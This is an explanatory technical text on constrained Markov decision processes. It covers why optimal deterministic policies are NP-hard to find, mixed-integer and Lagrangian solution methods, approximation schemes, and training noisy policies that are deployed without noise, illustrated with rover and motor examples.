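A designer may insist on a deterministic policy even when a randomised one would have a lower cost, for instance because aviation rules may not permit random choices. In the three-speed example, this raises the cost from 2.6 to 7. Planning is also harder, because a linear program finds the best randomised policy, but finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every instance unless P = NP. Exact methods still solve many problems of useful size. With a single budget, a planner can get close to the optimum in polynomial time if the policy may use memory.

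### Why fixed actions make the problem harder

A Hamiltonian cycle is a route that visits every site on a map exactly once and returns to the start. Deciding whether a map has one is NP-complete. *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (Feinberg, 2000) showed that this problem is a special case of finding the best deterministic policy for a discounted CMDP.

The connection comes from discounting, which allows a limit on expected cost to encode the length of a loop. Suppose a rover moves between sites along one-way tracks and always leaves a given site by the same track. It either returns to its base every $k$ steps or never returns. If it returns, its discounted number of visits to the base is

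$$1 + \gamma^k + \gamma^{2k} + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^k}.$$

With four sites and $\gamma = 0.9$, loops of two, three and four sites give 5.26, 3.69 and 2.91 discounted visits to the starting site, and a rover that never returns makes one visit. Requiring at least $1/(1-0.9^4) \approx 2.91$ visits rules out policies that never return. If the objective is to minimise visits under this constraint, the minimum equals the bound only if some loop covers all four sites. An algorithm that finds the best deterministic stationary policy would therefore detect Hamiltonian cycles.

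A randomised policy can reach 2.91 visits without such a loop, for example by choosing a two-site loop with probability 0.45 and otherwise choosing a policy that never returns. Solving the linear program therefore doesn't determine whether the map has a Hamiltonian cycle.

*Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues, 2019) gives a shorter proof, which also shows that the difficulty remains when policies can use memory. Suppose a rover starts in one of four places, with probabilities proportional to 3, 5, 6 and 10, and then drives to one of two shelters. It must reach each shelter with probability at least 1/2. The two probabilities add up to 1, so both must equal 1/2. A deterministic policy would have to send the rover to the first shelter from places whose numbers add up to 12, half the total, and no such selection exists. A policy that flips a fair coin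 at every starting place meets both requirements.

With many places and large numbers, deciding whether a suitable selection exists is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete. The rover makes only one decision, so remembering its history would not help.

Checking a given deterministic stationary policy is easy, because its expected costs can be found by solving a set of linear equations. But there are too many policies to check them all, often more than $10^{10{,}000}$ in the benchmarks of Delgrange and colleagues. With one budget, a planner can find a policy that meets it, though not necessarily the best one, by minimising the constrained cost as in an ordinary MDP. Even finding a deterministic policy that meets two budgets is NP-hard, as McMahan notes.

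### Decisions that share a budget

Suppose a rover will reach one of three sites, each with probability 1/3, and can survey it or skip it. Its average energy use must not exceed 30 units.

| Site | Energy for a survey | Value of a survey | Added to average energy | Added to average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 27 | 10 | 9 |
| B | 45 | 36 | 15 | 12 |
| C | 45 | 33 | 15 | 11 |

The best deterministic policy surveys B and C, for an average value of 23. The best randomised policy always surveys A and B and surveys C with probability 1/3, for an average of 24.67.

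A Bellman equation fails here because it solves each state separately, given the values of the states that can follow it. The right decision at A depends on the decisions at B and C, even though a run that reaches A never reaches B or C. The rover should survey A if it would skip C, but not if it would survey both B and C, because those surveys use up the whole budget. Tracking the energy used so far does not help either, though it is enough when a limit must hold on every run. The rover has used no energy when it arrives at A, and the right decision there depends on how much it would have used in other runs.

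*Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality* (2023) notes that no dynamic-programming equation is available for the best deterministic stationary policy. Chen and Blankenship derived such equations for deterministic policies that may use the history, but gave no specific algorithm for computing the value functions, which depend on much more than the current state.

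With a single budget, the linear program bounds the loss from using a deterministic policy. Its solution mixes at most two deterministic policies that differ in one state, and at least one of them stays within the budget. In the survey example, the policy that surveys A and B stays within the budget and has a value of 21, so the designer knows before any search that the best deterministic policy is worth between 21 and 24.67. With two budgets, both policies in the mix may violate a budget, as the slow and fast policies do in the three-speed example.

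### Mixed-integer programs

A planner can force the linear program to choose one action per state by adding a binary variable $\Delta(s,a)$ for each state and action. Dolgov and Durfee (2005), in *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs*, introduced this approach. The extra constraints are

$$\sum_a \Delta(s,a) \le 1, \qquad x(s,a) \le M\,\Delta(s,a), \qquad \Delta(s,a) \in \{0,1\}.$$

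The first allows at most one action in each state. The second sets the flow $x(s,a)$ to zero unless the policy uses action $a$ in state $s$. The constant $M$ must be at least as large as any flow the policy might need. The result is a mixed-integer program, which has both continuous and whole-number variables.

Solvers usually handle such programs by branch and bound. In the survey example, the solver first ignores the binary variables and finds a value of 24.67, with a random choice at C. It then splits the problem into two cases. If the rover never surveys C, the best value is 21, from A and B. If it always surveys C, the linear program gives 24, with a random choice at B. Splitting this second case gives 20 without B and 23 with B. All the remaining solutions are deterministic, so 23 is the optimum. On larger problems, the solver can also discard any case whose linear-program value is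 worse than the best deterministic policy found so far. In the worst case, the number of cases still grows exponentially.

Dolgov and Durfee also allowed costs with different discount factors. Each discount factor has its own occupancy measure, and all of them must come from the same policy. This is easier to formulate for deterministic policies, because the same binary variables can control every occupancy measure and the program stays linear apart from the whole-number requirement. For randomised stationary policies, each action's share of a state's occupancy must be the same in every measure, which is not a linear condition. Feinberg proved that finding the best stationary policy in a related problem with several discount factors is NP-hard even if the policy may randomise.

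The constant $M$ is easy to choose for discounted costs, because the flows sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 20 at $\gamma = 0.95$. Schmalz and Trevizan show that the same approach fails for shortest path problems. Suppose a rover can drive straight to its goal, or back and forth between its start and a neighbouring cell. The balance equations allow one unit of flow to reach the goal while any amount circulates in the loop. A linear program that maximizes the flow is therefore unbounded.

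If $M$ is too small, it may exclude the best policy or even every policy. If it excludes every policy, the designer cannot tell whether the limits are impossible to meet or $M$ is too low. If $M$ is very large, rounding can let the policy randomise. For example, when $M$ is a million, a solver that accepts 0.000001 as zero would allow a flow of 1 through a forbidden action.

Schmalz and Trevizan prove that $p^{-n}$ is always large enough, where $p$ is the smallest positive transition probability and $n$ is the number of non-goal states. Some problems need a value this large. If a rover must make 20 successful moves in a row, each with probability 0.5, and every failure sends it back to the start, it fails more than a million times on average before it succeeds. For most maps, however, the bound is too large to use.

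Better bounds are available in special cases. If a run can never return to a state, $M = 1$ is enough. If every move uses at least 2 units of energy and the energy budget is 100, no flow can exceed 50. For other problems, Schmalz and Trevizan give a procedure that needs no knowledge of the task:

1. Start with a small $M$ and multiply it by a constant, such as 10, until the program has a solution.
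2. Divide the cost of that solution by the cost of the cheapest action. The best policy cannot take more actions than this on average, so the result is a safe value for $M$.
3. If this value is larger than the current $M$, solve the program again with it.

The procedure never stops if no deterministic policy meets the limits. The planner can instead avoid $M$ by using "special ordered sets", which commercial solvers accept. Each set is a group of variables of which at most one may be non-zero. The planner puts each state's flows in one set, and the solver branches on the flows themselves.

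Delgrange and colleagues faced the same difficulty with loops and developed their own mixed-integer programs for undiscounted rewards. They approximated the trade-offs that deterministic stationary policies can achieve on 13 benchmarks, including models with tens of thousands of states. Their method also allows a fixed amount of memory, which they add to the state.

A little memory can greatly improve a deterministic policy. In one example, a robot tries to maximize its probabilities of reaching two goals. One deterministic stationary policy reaches each goal with probability 0.7, and the alternatives reach one goal with certainty but never the other. A deterministic policy that remembers whether it has visited a particular state can reach one goal with certainty and the other with probability 0.8.

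### Searching without the full program

The full mixed-integer program includes every state, so it soon becomes too large to solve. Schmalz and Trevizan's planner, i2-dual-det, adds states gradually, as i-dual does for randomised policies. To estimate the cost beyond the states it has added so far, it solves simplified versions of the problem within the same program and requires each action's expected number of uses to be the same in all of them. These estimates take the constraints into account and never exceed the cost of the best randomised policy, so they are also lower bounds for deterministic policies. Once the planner finds a policy that stays within the states it has added, that policy is optimal.

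Solving a mixed-integer program exactly at every stage would waste time, because the early solutions are used only to decide where to search next. The planner can solve ordinary linear programs first, or accept approximate solutions until the final stages. In preliminary tests on 45 problems, versions with these shortcuts solved between 39 and 45, and those without them solved 23.

*An anytime algorithm for constrained stochastic shortest path problems with deterministic policies* (Hong and Williams, 2023) describes a two-stage method. The first stage searches for the best Lagrange multipliers and keeps the best policy it finds that meets the constraints. The second stage goes through deterministic policies in order of their Lagrangian value and stops when no remaining policy can beat the best one found so far.

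In the survey example, the best Lagrange multiplier for energy is 11/15 per unit. The Lagrangian value is the average value of the surveys minus 11/15 times the amount by which energy use exceeds the 30-unit budget. This amount is zero or negative for a policy within the budget, so the policy's Lagrangian value is at least its actual value.

| Sites surveyed | Lagrangian value | Average energy | Average value |
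|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 24.67 | 40 | 32 |
| A and B | 24.67 | 25 | 21 |
| A and C | 23.67 | 25 | 20 |
| A | 23.67 | 10 | 9 |
| B and C | 23 | 30 | 23 |

The search first finds the policy that surveys A and B, but it cannot stop there because later policies might be worth up to 24.67. When it reaches the policy that surveys B and C, whose value is 23, no remaining policy has a higher Lagrangian value, so this policy is optimal. By then, the search has examined five of the eight policies. On a large problem, the second stage is practical only if few policies have a Lagrangian value better than the optimum.

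Schmalz and Trevizan therefore classify problems by whether a planner can find an acceptable policy by adjusting the multipliers. A problem is trivial if the best policy without limits already meets them. It is linearisable if, for some multipliers, the planner finds a policy that meets the limits, whether or not that policy is the best one that does. Every solvable problem with one limit is linearisable, because a large enough multiplier makes the planner minimise the constrained quantity. They call the remaining problems interesting, and the first stage of Hong and Williams' method cannot find an acceptable policy for any of them.

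### Where each method succeeds and fails

Schmalz and Trevizan compared the methods in five kinds of task:

- a drone must rescue a survivor quickly on limited fuel;
- elevators must carry passengers within limits on each passenger's waiting and travel times;
- a robot must stack blocks that can explode, with a limit on how many it destroys on average;
- a printer with unreliable parts must print four pages within limits on failures and the use of certain parts;
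- a car must cross a road network with frequent flat tyres and separate limits on several sources of spare tyres.

Each run had 30 minutes, 4 GB of memory and one processor core. The table counts the runs in which each method found a policy and proved it optimal, across the settings that at least one method solved. The last two columns show i2-dual-det with an automatically chosen $M$ and with special ordered sets.

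| Task | Runs | Full program | Hong and Williams | i2-dual-det with $M$ | i2-dual-det with ordered sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 120 | 0 | 109 | 23 | 26 |
| Elevators | 120 | 120 | 97 | 55 | 68 |
| Exploding blocks | 120 | 0 | 120 | 112 | 120 |
| Printer | 210 | 0 | 120 | 150 | 145 |
| Flat tyres | 270 | 92 | 30 | 170 | 263 |

No method was best on every problem. The full program solved every elevator problem because those problems were small, but it solved none of the rescue, block or printer problems. Hong and Williams' method did best when the limits were easy to handle with Lagrange multipliers. In the flat-tyre task, some multipliers select a policy that meets the limits, but many policies that violate them tie with it. With two limits, their method solved only the smallest setting.

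The tightness of a limit can affect solving time more than the size of the problem does. In one block-stacking problem with a limit of 0.2 destroyed blocks on average, Hong and Williams' method took 0.2 seconds and i2-dual-det with ordered sets took 1.6 seconds. With a limit of 0.17, they took 838 and 17 seconds.

In the block, printer and tyre tasks, the 30 runs in each setting used the same problem with different random seeds, so the 270 tyre runs cover only nine problems.

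A designer may also accept a good policy without proof that it is optimal. In the rescue task, Hong and Williams' method found an acceptable policy in every run, on average within 1.5% of its lower bound. In the tyre task, it found none before the cut-off. It is also slow to detect limits that no policy can meet, because it has to go through all the policies. i2-dual-det detected within a second that no policy could solve a three-block problem. On the same problem, Hong and Williams' method had examined 3,000 policies without an answer when Schmalz and Trevizan stopped it after 30 minutes.

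### A polynomial-time approximation

McMahan's scheme finds a nearly optimal deterministic policy in polynomial time. It calculates the lowest cost of achieving each possible value, then selects the highest value whose cost fits the budget.

To make a Bellman equation possible, McMahan adds a value demand $v$ to the state. This is the expected value that the policy must still earn from that point on. When the policy chooses an action $a$ in state $s$, it also sets a demand $v_{s'}$ for every state $s'$ that might come next, such that

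$$r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v_{s'} \ge v,$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward. For a limit on expected cost, the lowest cost with $h$ steps left is

$$C_h(s,v) = \min_{a,\,(v_{s'})} \Big\{ c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, C_{h-1}(s',v_{s'}) \Big\},$$

where the minimum covers only choices that satisfy the first inequality. With no steps left, the cost is zero if the remaining demand is zero or less, and infinite otherwise. Once the planner has set the demands, each branch is a separate problem, because its only link to the others is the value it has to earn.

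In the survey example, the demand at the start determines which sites the rover surveys.

| Average value demanded | Cheapest choice of surveys | Average energy |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0, up to 9 | A | 10 |
| Above 9, up to 12 | B | 15 |
| Above 12, up to 21 | A and B | 25 |
| Above 21, up to 23 | B and C | 30 |
| Above 23, up to 32 | A, B and C | 40 |

The highest demand that fits the budget of 30 is 23. The policy meets it by demanding 0 at A, 36 at B and 33 at C, which average 23.

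Setting these demands is itself hard. If each of $n$ next states can have a demand of either zero or some fixed amount, there are $2^n$ combinations. Finding the combination with the lowest cost that gives enough value is a version of the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. McMahan therefore deals with the next states one at a time and keeps track only of the total value given by the choices so far. If two partial choices give the same value, the planner needs only the one with the lower cost.

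The number of different totals can still grow exponentially, so the planner rounds each demand and each partial total down to a multiple of

$$\delta = \frac{\epsilon}{H(S+1)+1},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $S$ the number of states and $\epsilon$ the acceptable loss of value. Each step adds an error of at most $(S+1)\delta$, and rounding the initial demand adds one more $\delta$, so the total loss is at most $\epsilon$. Rounding a demand down only makes it easier to meet, so the scheme never overlooks a solvable problem. It also doesn't round the costs, so the policy stays within the budget exactly.

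If some deterministic policy meets the budget, the scheme returns one whose value is within $\epsilon$ of the best; otherwise it reports that none exists. The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and in $1/\epsilon$, as long as the rewards are not extremely large. A second version, for non-negative rewards, guarantees at least $1-\epsilon$ times the best value. The same method works for a limit on expected cost, on the total cost of every run, or on the accumulated cost at every step.

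McMahan's faster version runs in polynomial time, but it can still take very long. Its running time is proportional to $H^5 S^4 A\, r_{\max}^2/\epsilon^2$, where $A$ is the number of actions and $r_{\max}$ the largest reward. With 50 steps, 100 states, eight actions, rewards of at most 1 and an acceptable loss of 1, this expression is about $2.5 \times 10^{17}$. A robot's move usually leads to only a few cells, which reduces the work considerably, but the bound does not guarantee that the method is practical on an ordinary map.

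The scheme assumes a fixed number of steps. McMahan extends it to discounted problems by cutting off the run once the remaining rewards are negligible. With a discount factor of 0.95 and rewards of at most 1 per step, the discounted rewards after 104 steps add up to less than 0.1. The extension also assumes that the robot can always take a zero-cost action after the cutoff, so that it does not exceed the budget.

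The scheme excludes chance constraints, which limit the probability of exceeding a budget, and problems with more than one of the limits above. These exclusions are unavoidable if the policy must meet the limits exactly, because even finding a policy that meets them is NP-hard in the excluded cases. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) therefore lets the policy exceed each limit by a small amount. The policy gives each next state a budget instead of a value demand. With an average budget of 30 in the survey example, it could assign 0 units to A and 45 each to B and C.

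The later scheme handles chance constraints and any fixed number of limits, and its policies have at least the value of the best policy that stays within the limits. Because its policies may slightly exceed the limits, it is less suitable for a hard limit such as a battery, where even a small overrun may strand the rover. If the number of limits grows with the size of the problem, finding a policy that nearly meets them all is again NP-hard.

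Both schemes produce deterministic policies that are generally not stationary in the original state. After each move, the rover looks up the demand or budget assigned to the state it has reached, and its action depends on that number and on the time, so it may act differently in the same cell on different occasions. A designer who needs one fixed action per cell still has to use a mixed-integer program or one of the searches.

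Approximating the best stationary policy may also be hard. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies a related model with constraints on parts of the process. In that model, for any fixed discount factor, there is a level of accuracy at which finding a near-optimal stationary policy is NP-hard, even if the policy may slightly exceed the limits. The proof uses problems that end within four steps, so the difficulty does not come from long runs. The result does not directly cover ordinary CMDPs.

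### How much value determinism costs

The loss from requiring a deterministic policy varies widely between problems. It was 4.4 units of money in the three-speed example and about 7% of the value in the survey example. There was no loss in two of the four block-stacking settings, where Schmalz and Trevizan found that the best deterministic policy has the same cost as the Lagrangian dual, and therefore as the best randomised policy.

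*Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (Helmeczi, Kavaklioglu and Cevik, 2022) measures the loss on six problems in which the agent cannot observe its state directly. It replaces the infinitely many possible beliefs with a finite grid and compares a linear program with a mixed-integer one, using 100 starting beliefs at each of three budget levels.

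With a fixed number of steps, the two programs gave almost the same value in four of the six problems. The exceptions were a small navigation grid and a task in which the agent crosses a grid, checks rocks and samples the good ones. With only five steps, a tight budget could prevent a deterministic agent from reaching its goal. In problems without a final step, many deterministic policies did substantially worse than randomised ones.

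Helmeczi and colleagues attribute the difference to how the policies use time. With a fixed number of steps, a deterministic policy can choose different actions at different times, so it can spread costly observations over the run. A stationary policy cannot do this without randomising. Navigation was again an exception, because an agent with unlimited time could take a longer route to the goal at little extra cost. Even in the rock-sampling task, at least 80% of the starting beliefs had a deterministic policy within 1% of the randomised one.

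These percentages compare values calculated on the grid, which only approximates the original problem. When Helmeczi and colleagues simulated their randomised policies for problems without a final step, some exceeded their budgets, in one case by 28%. The percentages therefore measure the loss from requiring a deterministic policy in the approximate model, and the loss in the original problem may differ.

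The extra computing time was often a bigger drawback than the lost value. With 20 steps, Helmeczi and colleagues solved each problem at 100 budget levels, allowing 1,000 seconds for each. The mixed-integer program ran out of time at 23 of the 100 levels in the standard "tiger" test problem and at 13 in the rock-sampling task. The linear program for rock sampling was the fastest of the six to solve, so a designer cannot use the randomised problem to predict how long the deterministic one will take. For problems without a final step, the programs were much smaller and the deterministic constraint made no noticeable difference to the running time.

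## Training with randomness and deploying without it

The planners described so far compute a policy from known transition probabilities. If the designer does not know these probabilities, the robot can learn a policy by trial and error, usually in a simulator, through reinforcement learning. When the actions are continuous, such as motor currents, the training program usually adds random noise to the policy's actions. Designers often remove the noise after training and run only the mean action, which makes the policy deterministic. This changes the expected costs, so a policy that met its budget in training may exceed it in use.

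### Why training uses noise

Noise makes the robot try actions that its current policy would not choose. It also shows the algorithm how to improve the policy. Suppose the policy chooses an action $a$ with mean $\theta$ and Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and the action leads to a cost $X$. The slope of the expected cost is then

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,\mathbb{E}[X] = \mathbb{E}\left[X\,\frac{a-\theta}{\sigma^2}\right].$$

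If actions above the mean tend to lead to higher costs, the slope is positive and the algorithm lowers $\theta$. It can estimate the slope from sampled actions and their costs, without a model of the robot. Algorithms that work this way are called policy gradient methods.

In *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024), Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues describe training with noise and deploying without it as common practice. They argue that randomised controllers typically do not meet the reliability, safety and traceability standards for autonomous driving and industrial plants.

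With little noise, the training objective is close to the cost of the deterministic policy, but learning is slow and can get stuck at a poor local optimum. Because the formula divides by $\sigma^2$, the variance of the estimate grows roughly as $1/\sigma^2$. Halving the noise level $\sigma$ therefore takes about four times as many runs for the same accuracy.

Some methods avoid this formula by learning the value of each action and moving the policy towards better actions. They still collect data with a different policy from the one they are learning, and Montenegro and colleagues note that this makes the methods hard to analyse. Practical versions are also sensitive to their settings.

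### What changes when the noise is removed

Suppose a controller sets a motor current $a$, and the motor gives off heat $a^2$. The designer wants the current close to 2 and penalizes deviations by $(a-2)^2$, but average heat must not exceed 1. During training, the current has mean $\theta$ and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average heat is then $\theta^2 + 0.25$, so the best mean within the limit is 0.866.

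| | In training | Noise removed | Best fixed current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean current | 0.866 | 0.866 | 1 |
| Average heat | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Average tracking cost | 1.54 | 1.29 | 1 |

Removing the noise lowers both costs. The policy then leaves a quarter of its heat budget unused, so its tracking cost is higher than that of the best fixed current.

Now suppose the current runs through a heater that must keep a battery warm. The heater must give off at least 1 unit of heat on average, and the designer wants to use as little current as possible. Training again gives a mean current of 0.866, which meets the requirement when the training noise is present. Without the noise, the heater gives off only 0.75 units of heat, 25% less than required.

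For small noise, the difference depends on the curvature of the cost $f$:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(a)] \approx f(\theta) + \tfrac{\sigma^2}{2} f''(\theta).$$

Removing the noise lowers the cost $f$ if it curves upwards and raises it if it curves downwards. Over a long run, $f$ must include each action's effect on later states, so the designer may not know which way it curves.

The designer can check by running the policy without noise and measuring its costs. In both examples, training with a heat threshold of 1.25 instead of 1 would give a mean current of 1, which is the best fixed choice. The correction depends on the noise level, so the designer has to measure the correction again if the noise changes.

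### Training under a budget with C-PG

*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) analyses training with randomness and deploying without it for problems with budgets. Its algorithm, C-PG, can either perturb every action separately (action noise) or perturb the policy's parameters once before a run (parameter noise), in which case the robot follows the resulting deterministic policy to the end. This resembles the choice between picking an action at random at every visit to a state and picking a policy at random in advance.

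Let $J_0(\theta)$ be the expected cost to minimise and $J_i(\theta)$ the expected costs with budgets $\beta_i$. C-PG uses the regularised Lagrangian

$$L_\omega(\theta,\lambda) = J_0(\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^{K}\lambda_i\big(J_i(\theta)-\beta_i\big) - \frac{\omega}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\lambda_i^2,$$

where $\omega$ is a small positive number. The last term discourages large Lagrange multipliers and, like the entropy bonus of Lu and colleagues, damps the oscillations of primal-dual methods. Each iteration has three steps:

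1. Run the noisy policy several times and estimate the expected costs and their gradients.
2. Change the policy parameters slightly in the direction that lowers $L_\omega$.
3. Estimate the costs of the new policy and change each multiplier in proportion to $J_i - \beta_i - \omega\lambda_i$, without letting it fall below zero.

For a fixed policy, the best multiplier is $\lambda_i = (J_i - \beta_i)_+/\omega$, which is positive only if the policy exceeds the budget. C-PG therefore settles slightly above any budget that restricts the policy. In the motor example without noise, $\omega = 0.1$ gives an average heat of 1.09. The excess is at most $\omega$ times the size of the original problem's multipliers, so the designer can reduce it with a smaller $\omega$ or offset it by tightening the budget in advance.

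Removing the noise changes each expected cost by at most $L\sigma\sqrt{d}$, where $L$ limits how quickly the cost can change and $d$ is the number of action dimensions for action noise or of policy parameters for parameter noise. With action noise, $L$ also depends on the length of the run. Parameter noise may therefore be better for a long task with a simple controller, and action noise for a large neural network that controls only a few motors. The bound is loose for smooth costs. In the motor example, halving the noise cuts the change in heat to a quarter, from 0.25 to 0.0625, while the bound falls by half.

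The convergence proof also assumes weak gradient domination, which means that the Lagrangian can be nearly flat only where the policy is nearly optimal for the current multipliers, up to an error $b/\alpha$. After enough iterations, the error measure for the deterministic policy is at most

$$\epsilon + \frac{b}{\alpha} + 4\left(1+\frac{K J_{\max}}{\omega}\right)L\sigma\sqrt{d},$$

where $J_{\max}$ is the largest possible total cost and $b$ itself grows with the noise. This measure limits both the excess cost and the budget violations.

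The number of iterations grows as $\omega^{-3}\sigma^{-2}\epsilon^{1-4/\psi}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. The exponent $\psi$ lies between 1 and 2 and is larger if the Lagrangian stays steeper near its minimum. Montenegro and colleagues suggest making $\omega$ and $\sigma$ proportional to $\epsilon$, which gives between $\epsilon^{-6}$ and $\epsilon^{-8}$ iterations. But the last term in the bound contains $\sigma/\omega$, which does not shrink if both fall together, and they acknowledge that a constant error remains.

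Reducing the noise in proportion to $\epsilon^2$ would remove this part of the error, but the same formula then gives between $\epsilon^{-8}$ and $\epsilon^{-10}$ iterations. The bound may be too pessimistic, because it uses the largest multipliers that the algorithm allows. However, Montenegro and colleagues point out that very low noise also slows learning in practice.

### When no saddle point exists

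C-PG's guarantee for the deployed policy also requires a saddle point, a policy and a set of multipliers that are each the best response to the other. Montenegro and colleagues assume one saddle point for the noisy policies and another for the deterministic ones, because either can exist without the other. A saddle point exists only if the duality gap is zero. In the three-speed example, the gap for deterministic policies is 4.4, so they have no saddle point.

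A deterministic policy can also do worse than a random one when actions are continuous. Suppose a throttle setting $a$ between 0 and 1 uses $a$ units of energy and produces $a^2$ units of progress, because friction absorbs most of the effort at low settings. Average energy use must not exceed 0.5. The best fixed setting is 0.5, which produces 0.25 units of progress. Choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability produces 0.5 units on average. If the designer replaced this random choice with its mean, average energy use would stay the same but average progress would halve.

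With a Lagrange multiplier of 1 on energy, settings 0 and 1 tie for the best Lagrangian value. At setting 0.5 the slope is zero, but the value is 0.25 worse. The error $b/\alpha$ that gradient domination allows must therefore be at least 0.25, which equals the duality gap. C-PG's bound cannot guarantee a near-optimal policy here, however long training lasts.

Noise can also hide the loss during training. With a mean setting of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the average progress is about 0.29, compared with 0.25 without noise. An algorithm that could adjust its noise level would raise it, because randomness here improves the objective without using more energy. C-PG's analysis avoids this by keeping the noise level fixed, but practitioners often learn it or gradually reduce it during training.

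The theorems on atomless continuous states show that the gap can be closed if the policy may depend on the state in any way. If the state includes a sensor reading $x$, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the policy can use $x$ in place of the coin, as with the thermometer in the three-speed example, and achieve progress of 0.5. But a controller whose setting is a linear function of $x$ achieves at most 0.33, which it reaches with $a = x$, for example. Designers usually train controllers of a fixed form, so a zero gap over all deterministic policies does not guarantee a zero gap for the controller they use.

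### Learning a deterministic policy directly

*Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* presents D-PGPD, an algorithm that keeps the policy deterministic throughout training. In each state, it looks for an action with a higher value under the current multiplier, after subtracting a penalty for moving far from the previous action. It updates the multiplier at the same time. Further penalties on large actions and large multipliers damp the oscillations.

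The convergence proof requires the value to be concave in the action, at least after a penalty on large actions. This condition holds for some standard control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, but not for the throttle, where progress is convex in the action. A large enough penalty would restore concavity, but it would also change the problem and add an error to the guarantee that more training would not remove.

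A deterministic policy does not explore by itself. Montenegro and colleagues object that D-PGPD depends on randomness in the environment and may struggle where there is too little. But the sample-based version also gets variety by starting simulated runs from states and actions drawn from a preset distribution. This requires a simulator that can start in any of those states, since a designer could not easily put a real robot in a chosen position at a chosen speed thousands of times.

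Montenegro and colleagues also criticise D-PGPD for handling only one constraint. The D-PGPD paper uses a single constraint for simplicity and says that the results extend to several.

The main drawback is the amount of data required. With exact values, D-PGPD needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-6}$ iterations. If it must estimate them, each iteration needs about $\epsilon^{-12}$ simulated runs, for a total of about $\epsilon^{-18}$ runs. Halving the permitted error then multiplies the bound by about 262,000. For C-PG, the factor is between 64 and 256 at the rates that Montenegro and colleagues suggest, or between 256 and 1,024 if the noise falls as $\epsilon^2$. These are upper bounds under different assumptions, so they cannot be used to predict how many runs either algorithm needs on a particular robot.

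### Tests in simulation

The D-PGPD experiments compared the sample-based version with PGDual, a method that uses Lagrange multipliers without the extra penalties. In one task, an agent had to reach the origin of a plane while limiting its speed. Over 40,000 iterations, D-PGPD's oscillations died down and its final policy met the limit. PGDual achieved a similar average return but kept oscillating, and its final policy violated the limit. Results were similar after 10,000 iterations on another task, controlling the velocity of a fluid.

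Montenegro and colleagues tested C-PG against D-PGPD and PGDual on a version of the navigation task, using 10,000 iterations of 100 runs each. C-PG converged faster and met the limit more reliably, while the other two were unstable. Part of the difference may come from the costs, which Montenegro and colleagues describe as quadratic. The D-PGPD paper used absolute values in its own sample-based test because quadratic penalties can cause instability. C-PG was also trained on undiscounted runs of 100 steps, while the other two were trained on discounted runs of 1,000 steps.

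C-PG also needed fewer runs than two existing primal-dual methods, NPG-PD and RPG-PD, in a grid world with walls and an average cost limit of 0.2. It used 10 runs per iteration to train a policy with 196 parameters. The other two needed at least 196 additional runs per iteration, because they estimate a value for every state and every state-action pair. Removing the randomness from C-PG's policy made almost no difference in this task.

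In a two-dimensional control task with a limit of 0.9 on the cost of the actions, C-PG again needed fewer runs than continuous versions of the same two methods. For policies trained with action noise, removing the noise clearly lowered the constrained cost, and the resulting deterministic policies consistently met the limit. The motor example shows why this can happen when noise adds to the cost. For policies trained with parameter noise, the noisy and deterministic versions behaved similarly.

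Montenegro and colleagues also trained policies for two simulated robots, a swimmer and a one-legged hopper, with a limit on the energy used for control. They used noise variances from 0.01 to 1, with 3,000 iterations of 100 runs for each setting, and then removed the noise. The resulting change in the constrained cost grew with the noise level for both action noise and parameter noise. The change in the main objective also grew with action noise, but with parameter noise it grew only where the learned policy performed reasonably well.

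Parameter noise made learning steadier, but too much prevented the algorithm from learning a good policy. For each robot, an intermediate noise level gave the best deterministic policy within the energy limit. A designer can find this level by training at several noise levels and comparing the policies after removing the noise. Comparing training scores instead could favour a policy that depends on its noise to perform well or stay within the limit. None of these tests used a physical robot, whose actuators and sensors add their own noise.

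## What deterministic and stationary policies change on a physical robot

Ahmadi and colleagues call deterministic stationary policies "more convenient to implement on actual robots" and add that a designer can compute them offline. They give no measurements for either claim, and their rover was simulated. McMahan describes deterministic policies as predictable, easy to implement, reliable for autonomous vehicles and good for coordinating several agents. For ease of implementation, McMahan cites Feinberg's proof that finding such policies is NP-hard, which doesn't address hardware.

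Stationarity and determinism have different benefits on a robot. A stationary policy uses one rule for the whole run, which can save a lot of memory and testing. Determinism saves much less of both. Its main benefit is that engineers who know the robot's state also know its next action. Neither property ensures that a single mission stays within its budget.

In *Robot Planning with Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Feyzabadi tested a constrained planner in simulation and on a real robot, for tasks with ordered steps, such as a forklift loading an object before delivering it. Feyzabadi also writes that CMDPs are "not very popular in robot planning". A successful run shows that the planner works on hardware, but not that determinism makes a robot easier to build or operate. Testing that would require running a deterministic and a randomised policy on the same robot and task.

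### Storage and offline design

Ahmadi and colleagues' largest map has 400 cells and eight actions. Storing an action takes 3 bits, so a table with one action per cell takes 1,200 bits, or 150 bytes.

| Policy | Storage in bytes |
|---|---|
| One fixed action per cell | 150 |
| The same, but with a random choice between two actions in one cell | 156 |
| Separate probabilities for all eight actions in every cell | 11,200 |
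| A fixed action for each cell and each of 100 time steps | 15,000 |
| A fixed action for each cell and each of 1,000 levels of accumulated cost | 150,000 |
| A fixed action for each cell, time step and cost level | 15,000,000 |

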